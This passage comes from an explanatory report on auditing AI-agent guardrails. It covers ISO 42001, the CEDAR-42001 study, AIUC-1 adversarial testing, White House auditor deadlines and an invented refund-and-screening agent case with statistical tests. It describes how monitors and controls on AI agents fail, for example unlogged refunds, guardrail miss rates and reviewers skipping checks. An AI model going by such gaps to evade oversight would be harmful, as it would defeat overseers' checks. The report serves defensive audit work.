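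This arrangement is reasonable because no single miss rate could suit both a guardrail that blocks rude emails and one that blocks payments to fraudsters. A rate strict enough for payments would make many harmless uses impractical. A note to clause 6.1.1 leaves each organisation to adopt a definition of risk that suits its context, since definitions vary between industries. If auditors treated every measured miss as a nonconformity, companies would write easier tests, because better tests could lead to worse audit results.

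Customers may wrongly take an ISO 42001 certificate as proof that the agent is safe. Two companies can hold the same certificate even if one's purchasing agent misses 1% of confidential quotes and the other's misses 30%, and the certificates won't show the difference. The standard's introduction makes the more modest claim that a conforming organisation "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability".

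An auditor can challenge a lax limit if the risk assessment considered only the company's own losses, because clause 6.1.2 requires the company to assess consequences for individuals and societies too. But the auditor can't simply substitute a stricter limit. Customers who care about the miss rate have to ask for it.

### The CEDAR-42001 study

*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) tries to measure the gap between conforming to ISO 42001 and having strong evidence that its requirements work in practice. It divides clauses 4 to 10 into 159 questions, one for each requirement. An assessor answers the questions from a company's records, and software then applies 26 rules to grade each answer. Under these rules, an unmet requirement can become a major nonconformity if the problem is systemic, could have a serious physical impact or is critical to safety or security.

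The assessor also scores each answer from 0 to 4 on five measures of maturity. The study's main result uses the average of three of them: monitoring, improvement, and coordination across the parts of the system. An average of at least 2.5 counts as high assurance.

The researchers tried this on Meridian Robotics, a fictional operator of mobile robots. They gave it good physical safety measures, including an independent emergency stop, but weak management of its AI. It did not monitor how well its models performed in use and had no defined procedures for human oversight. Its statement of applicability listed some controls as implemented without any evidence that they operated.

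Of the 159 answers, 143 (89.9%) conformed to the standard, and 49 of those 143 (34.3%) reached high assurance. Of the other 16, eight were minor nonconformities, seven were major ones and one was an opportunity for improvement. When Surve and colleagues tried four other definitions of high assurance, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%.

Despite the 89.9%, a real company with seven major nonconformities could not get a certificate until it had corrected them. The study therefore does not directly show a certifiable company with weak assurance. But correcting those seven would still leave 94 conforming answers below the high-assurance threshold.

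Invented data can show that such a gap is possible and that this method can detect it, but not how common the gap is, because the researchers decided how good Meridian's records would be. They also wrote the questions, the scoring rules and the threshold. Trying other thresholds tests only that last choice, since the scores stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge these limits and note that they have not tested whether different assessors would agree.

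A low score also means that the evidence was weak, not that a control failed, because nobody tested a guardrail with a bad case. The obvious next study would apply the method at certified companies, with several assessors, and compare the scores with the results of independent technical tests.

The study also illustrates that a grade gives little information about what to fix. The researchers applied the method to public records of an October 2023 accident in which a Cruise robotaxi moved with a pedestrian trapped underneath. Two of the resulting nonconformities, one in the company's communication and one in the car's behaviour after the collision, were both graded major but needed different remedies.

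### What to look for in a certificate or report

The scope statement is the best place to start, because ISO 42001 lets the company set the boundaries of its management system. Meridian left its robots' communication network out of scope, even though it carried their stop commands. Similarly, a certificate for "the development of analytics software" would provide no information about the same company's purchasing agent.

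A customer should then check these points:

- **The agents covered.** The report or supporting documents should identify each agent by name, with its model version, tools and data sources.
- **The period.** A Type 1 report provides no evidence of how the controls operated. An ISO certificate can be valid today even though the last audit was eleven months ago.
- **The tests.** "The auditor inspected the policy" and "the tester submitted 299 bad emails" are very different evidence.
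- **The failures.** The customer should ask how many bad cases got through, what they had in common and whether the company retested. METR's reviewers lowered their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring after they saw withheld examples.
- **The auditor.** AS 2201 tells auditors who want to rely on another auditor's report to inquire about that auditor's reputation, competence and independence. Customers can do the same.

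A report without exceptions deserves as much attention as one with several, because the guardrails may have worked perfectly or the auditor may have tested very little. Warning signs include a system description that could fit any company, tests with no sample sizes, and a test period that began before the company had the guardrail. The customer can ask for the working record of one test, such as the list of sampled payments and the evidence for each. The auditor may refuse, but the company should have its own copy of the underlying records.

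### AIUC-1: testing the agent itself

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is an American start-up that raised $15 million in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Its AIUC-1 standard applies to individual agents, whereas ISO 42001 applies to the organisation around them.

Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, describes the certification process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). A company seeking certification first chooses which agents to certify. AIUC compares the company's policies and technical safeguards with the standard and helps it close the gaps. AIUC then tests the agent with attacks and other difficult cases, covering risks such as leaked data and unsafe use of tools. Finally, an outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. Most companies finish in four to eight weeks.

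AIUC issues the AIUC-1 certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that contributed to the standard, describes quarterly attack tests and an annual review of controls. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, says the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before certification. That is far more testing than an ISO auditor would normally do, although thousands of prompts built from a few ideas would test much less than thousands of distinct ones.

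AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The control objective is that the agent can use only approved tools, within its transaction limits. The evidence includes the settings that enforce this and a log of the agent's tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority, and the report records the acceptance criteria, the findings and any retest. The company using the agent still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

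This is close to the combination of settings, records and seeded tests that a guardrail needs, but it still doesn't produce a guarantee. AIUC says that certification should not imply one, and that a provider's certificate does not show that a customer has configured the agent properly.

According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard did not define "AI agent", so a vendor could decide which of its products counted as one. Vendors could also meet some of the controls on safety and harm to society with documents alone. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so some of this may have changed. Because the certificate reflects only the annual audit, Zeltser recommends also asking for the latest quarterly test.

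### Who pays the tester

In all three schemes, the company being audited pays the auditor and usually chooses it. An auditor who is too strict may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Zeltser writes that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. He compares AIUC-1 with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

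The schemes differ in how they limit this pressure. India's accreditation board, NABCB, assesses ISO 42001 certifiers using its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which bars them from letting commercial or financial pressure compromise their impartiality. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also bars certifiers from offering consultancy on management systems. An accreditation body can check compliance with both rules if the certifier is accredited.

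AIUC-1 separates these roles less. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps companies prepare, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. Schellman, one of the auditors, says that it only assesses and gives no advice, which protects the final audit. But the auditor relies on technical tests by AIUC, which has already helped the client close its gaps.

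AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if a certified agent caused harm. This is a real incentive, but a leaked quote that never leads to a claim costs the insurer nothing. The strength of the incentive also depends on how many certified companies buy the insurance, which harms it covers and how much of each loss AIUC bears itself.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that reliance on a few testers or test methods can create false confidence across many companies at once. A customer with a lot at stake can reduce the problem by commissioning its own small test. Even 59 bad cases that the vendor has never seen would give the customer evidence not funded by the vendor.

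### The White House deadlines

The largest AI developers will soon face similar questions. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House's AI task force to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are also due to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Reuters reported the agreement in a story that The Jerusalem Post also published, as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

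A roadmap for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity is due by the end of December, according to CFi.CN's Chinese financial news report *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also mentions board reviews in January. The accord that sets these dates is voluntary, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it carries no penalties for missing them.

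The announced deadlines do not settle what the auditors will test, how many failures they will tolerate or whether they will publish the results. The companies have to hire the auditors a month before the minimum control standards are due. If those standards require only that certain controls exist, a developer could meet them with guardrails that have high miss rates. If the standards require measured miss rates, the audits could produce evidence missing from ISO 42001 certificates. Either way, an audit of a model's developer would not test the permissions, spending limits and screening instructions that a customer adds to its own agent.

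## A worked test of one customer-service agent

In this invented example, a company runs an AI agent that answers customers' messages for online shops. The agent handled 120,000 sessions from January to June and sent one message in each. It can refund up to $200 on its own, and larger refunds need a supervisor's approval. A screening model blocks any message that contains another customer's personal data. The shops want to see an ISO 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report, so in July a tester who did not build the agent checks whether the guardrails worked.

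In short form, the control statements are:

| Control | Required action | Failure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund hold | The payment software holds every refund above $200 until a supervisor approves it | A refund above $200 goes out without earlier approval | Zero |
| Refund review | The supervisor refuses refunds that break the shop's written policy | The supervisor approves one | 5% of improper refunds |
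| Message screening | The model blocks messages that contain another customer's personal data | A bad message passes, or the model blocks a good one | 2% of bad messages, 1% of good ones |

The approval step has two statements because the supervisor can make the wrong decision about a refund even when the software holds it correctly.

### The refund limit

The payment software's setting is "greater than 200.00" dollars, and the change record shows that nobody edited it during the period. In a test copy of the system, refunds of $199.99 and $200.00 go straight through and one of $200.01 waits for a supervisor. The rule therefore works on this path through the software.

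The tester then checks the real refunds in the agent's log. Of the 2,400 above $200, 2,397 have an approval dated before the payment. The other three went out on one afternoon in March, when the approval tool was down and the payment software released refunds instead of holding them.

The payment provider's ledger, which the agent cannot edit, lists 2,412 refunds above $200 under the agent's credentials. A tester who used only the log would report three deviations and a known cause.

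The ledger lists 12 more refunds than the log, but more than 12 could be missing from the log. If five logged refunds had never reached the ledger, for example, 17 would be missing. The tester therefore matches the two lists by refund number and finds 12 refunds that appear only in the ledger and none that appear only in the log. The approval tool has no record of the 12 either.

The company traces them to a tool that an engineer added in April to let the agent compensate customers for late parcels. The tool pays from the same account but does not apply the $200 limit or write to the log.

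### Why the 12 matter more than the 3

Anyone who checked the log could see the three refunds from March, but no test based on the log could have found the other 12, however many entries the tester examined. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard on evidence for financial audits, states that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. It also treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as generally more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone.

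The missing entries also cast doubt on other results. If one tool could pay customers without leaving a log entry, another might send messages without one. Under AS 1105, an auditor who gets inconsistent evidence from two sources has to resolve the inconsistency and consider its effect on the rest of the audit. The tester therefore compares the message provider's delivery records with the screening records and finds a screening decision for each of the 120,000 messages.

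With a limit of zero, the three logged refunds are enough to fail the control. If the company had allowed 0.5%, the control would pass based on the log alone (3 of 2,400, or 0.13%) but fail with the ledger included (15 of 2,412, or 0.62%).

Professional auditors make this mistake too. According to the PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024), about 17% of its inspectors' forms notifying audit firms of deficiencies in the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles concerned auditors not doing enough to check that data and reports, including the company's own, were accurate and complete.

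### Nine misses in 600

The tester runs the screening model on 600 messages that each contain another customer's personal data. Each message comes from a different situation, so the cases are independent. The model misses nine, or 1.5%.

The measured miss rate is below the 2% limit, and the company's managers want to record a pass. But the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 2.6%, so the true miss rate could still be above the limit. A model that misses exactly 2% of bad messages would miss nine or fewer out of 600 about 24% of the time.

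The result does not prove failure either. A model with a true miss rate of 1%, well within the limit, would miss nine or more about 15% of the time. At 95% confidence, a test of this size can have three outcomes:

| Misses in 600 | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | The miss rate is below 2% |
| 7 to 18 | The test does not settle the question |
| 19 or more | The miss rate is above 2% |

If the company kept running new sets of 600 cases until one had six misses or fewer, it would be doing something similar to what some drug manufacturers have done with laboratory tests. The US Food and Drug Administration calls this "testing into compliance" in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) and considers it unscientific. It advises laboratories to fix the maximum number of retests in advance, set a point at which testing ends and report every result.

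The agency also warns against averaging a failed result with passing retests to get a pass. Suppose a drug must contain 90% to 110% of the stated amount. A first test gives 89%, and two retests give 90% and 91%. The average is 90%, which looks like a pass, but the retests tend to confirm the low result.

New test messages provide new information about the screening model, unlike repeated measurements of one drug sample. The tester can therefore run a second test after writing down its size, the number of misses allowed and a commitment to stop after that test. The second test would have to be large. A model with a true miss rate of 1.5% would have about an 81% chance of passing a test that uses 4,500 new messages and allows 74 misses. A model at the 2% limit would have about a 9% chance of passing at least one of the two tests, so the tester should report both or make the second one stricter.

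Improving the model is probably cheaper. If the company can reduce the true miss rate to 0.5%, the new version would have about a 97% chance of passing a fresh 600-case test with the same limit of six misses.

Until then, the tester should record the result as inconclusive and report both the nine misses and the upper bound. The managers can keep using the model, but they should know that it might miss 2.6% of bad messages.

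### Five wrong blocks for every right one

The false-alarm rate looks much better, at 0.5% (30 of 6,000 acceptable messages wrongly blocked). Its upper bound of about 0.7% is within the 1% limit. Even so, most of the messages the model blocks in daily use are harmless.

Most of the messages the model blocks can be good ones, because bad messages are rare. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is bad, meaning it contains another customer's data. Then 120 of the 120,000 messages are bad and 119,880 are good. The model blocks 98.5% of the bad ones, or about 118, and 0.5% of the good ones, or about 599. Only 118 of the 717 blocks are correct, or about one in six.

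The test set gave no hint of this, because bad messages made up 9% of it. In the test, the model correctly blocked 591 messages and wrongly blocked 30, so 95% of its blocks were correct. The same model with the same error rates gives very different results as bad messages become rarer:

| Share of messages that are bad | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
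| 1 in 100 | 1,182 | 594 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 118 | 599 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 600 | 2% |

The company's staff review each blocked message and can release it. The workload is small, at about four messages a day, but the staff learn that blocked messages are usually harmless. After a few months, they may start releasing messages without reading them properly.

People who face frequent interruptions also look for ways to avoid them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

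Careless staff reviews could let through more bad messages than the model does. The model lets through about 2 of the 120 bad messages. If staff wrongly release 15% of the 118 it blocks, another 18 reach customers. The guardrail as a whole would then miss about 16% of bad messages, compared with 1.5% for the model alone.

Reducing the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.1% would help the staff, because wrong blocks would fall to about 120 and about half of all blocks would be correct. Lowering the miss rate would not help them. At the current false-alarm rate, only about one block in six would be correct even if the model caught every bad message. The company can also highlight the suspected personal data in each blocked message so the staff can check it quickly, and plant some bad messages among the blocks to measure how many the staff release by mistake.

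All these estimates assume that the model misses real leaks as often as it misses test messages, which may not be true.

### Complete records, wrong decisions

To test the supervisors, the tester plants 40 refund requests above $200 that clearly break a shop's written policy. Some ask for a second refund on the same item. The payment software cannot pay any of them. The supervisors approve six, or 15%, and the upper bound on their approval rate is about 27.5%.

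Forty cases are enough to show that the control has failed its 5% limit. If the supervisors wrongly approved only 5% of improper refunds, they would approve six or more out of 40 just 1.4% of the time. The 600 screening cases were inconclusive because their result was close to the limit, whereas this one is far above it.

Each of the six wrong approvals has a complete record, with the supervisor's name, the time and the decision. A tester who checked only the records would have passed all six.

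| | Record test | Seeded test |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | All 2,412 real refunds above $200 | 40 planted improper refunds |
| Question | Did a supervisor approve the refund before payment? | Did the supervisor refuse it? |
| Result | 15 without an approval | 6 wrongly approved |
| What it cannot find | Approvals that a supervisor should have refused | Refunds that never reached a supervisor |

A tester can also look for wrong decisions among real approvals. GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2025) describes an audit of a service provider within the US Department of Defense. The provider's staff were supposed to check that the amount paid to a contractor matched the amount claimed, but the auditor found a voucher they had approved even though the amounts differed.

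The tester could also draw a random sample from the 2,397 approved refunds and check each against the shop's policy. The tester could then estimate how much money the shop wrongly refunded, which the seeded test cannot show because the tester chose how many improper requests to plant.

### What an ISO 42001 auditor might write

By the time the certification auditor arrives in September, the company has removed the compensation tool, changed the payment software so that it holds refunds during an outage, and scheduled a new test of the screening model. It has done nothing about the supervisors, because the head of customer service considers the complete approval records sufficient.

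According to NABCB's checklist for certifiers, an auditor must record each nonconformity against a specific requirement, state it clearly and identify the evidence in detail. The auditor might write:

| Requirement | Nonconformity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.8, event logs | The organisation did not log all of the agent's refunds while the agent was in use | The payment ledger lists 12 refunds above $200 that are not in the event log (refund numbers attached) |
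| 8.1, implementation of controls | The organisation did not apply its refund hold to every refund above $200 | 15 of 2,412 refunds have no approval record |
| 8.3, risk treatment | The organisation did not review a treatment that its own test had found ineffective | Supervisors approved 6 of 40 improper refunds in July, against a limit of 5%, and the risk treatment plan has not changed since February |

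The company could dispute the finding about event logs, because A.6.2.8 requires logs but does not list the events they must contain. The guidance in Annex B, which Aviso Consultancy reproduces, mentions tracing whether the system is operating as intended, but companies do not have to follow that guidance. The finding would be stronger if the company's own procedure required the log to record every refund. If the two sides cannot agree, the auditor has to record the disagreement.

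The auditor might grade the other two findings as minor and the missing log entries as major, because the company uses the same log to monitor its other guardrails. If this is an initial audit and the certifier cannot verify within six months that the company has corrected a major nonconformity, it has to repeat the second stage of the audit before recommending certification.

None of the findings mentions the compensation tool, because the auditor must not suggest a cause or a solution. GAO's report illustrates one advantage of this rule. GAO reviewed eight Defense Department audit reports in which the auditors could state a cause. For three of them, the audited organisations did not consistently do or document their own analysis, and generally reused the auditor's stated cause in their plans. According to the department's guidance, the cause an auditor states may not be the root cause.

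The auditor does not need to raise a finding about the screening model, because the company recorded the result as inconclusive and planned another test. If the company had recorded 1.5% as a pass, the auditor could have asked under clause 9.1 how the method ensured a valid result.

### What a SOC 2 auditor might write

A SOC 2 auditor would list the tests and results for the controls as the company describes them:

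| Control | Auditor's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor approves every refund above $200 before payment | Compared all 2,412 refunds in the payment ledger with approval records | 15 refunds had no approval |
| Supervisors refuse refunds that break the shop's policy | Inspected the company's seeded test and independently checked that all 40 requests broke the policy | Supervisors approved 6 of the 40 |
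| A model screens every outgoing message | Compared all 120,000 messages with screening records | No exceptions |

The last result is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model catches nearly all leaks. If the company had included the 2% limit in its description of the control, the auditor would also have had to address the inconclusive test. Likewise, if the company had listed only the first control, the auditor might never have examined the quality of the supervisors' decisions.

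Both refund controls failed, so a qualified opinion is likely unless another control, such as a daily check of all refunds by the finance department, met the same criterion. *SOC Qualified Opinions & What they Mean for Your Organization* (Pierce, 2018) describes such opinions as quite common.

### What remains untested

Even after all this work, the company has no evidence about several ways in which the agent could cause harm:

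- The tester did not check refunds of $200 or less. Some may be missing from the log or break a shop's policy, and the agent may have paid a $300 refund as two of $150.
- Nobody has tested the staff who review blocked messages. The 15% used above comes from the refund supervisors, who do a different job.
- Supervisors may also refuse refunds that customers are entitled to. The tester planted only improper requests, so the test could not measure this.
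- The 600 test messages went through the version of the screening model in use in July. If the company changed the model or its instructions in the spring, the result does not cover the earlier version.
- The share of bad messages, 1 in 1,000, is an assumption. The company can check it by having someone carefully read all the blocked messages and count the real leaks.
- No skilled attacker has tried to get another customer's data out of the agent, adjusting the request after each block.
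- The screening model looks only for personal data. It would not stop a message that promises a customer a refund the shop does not owe.
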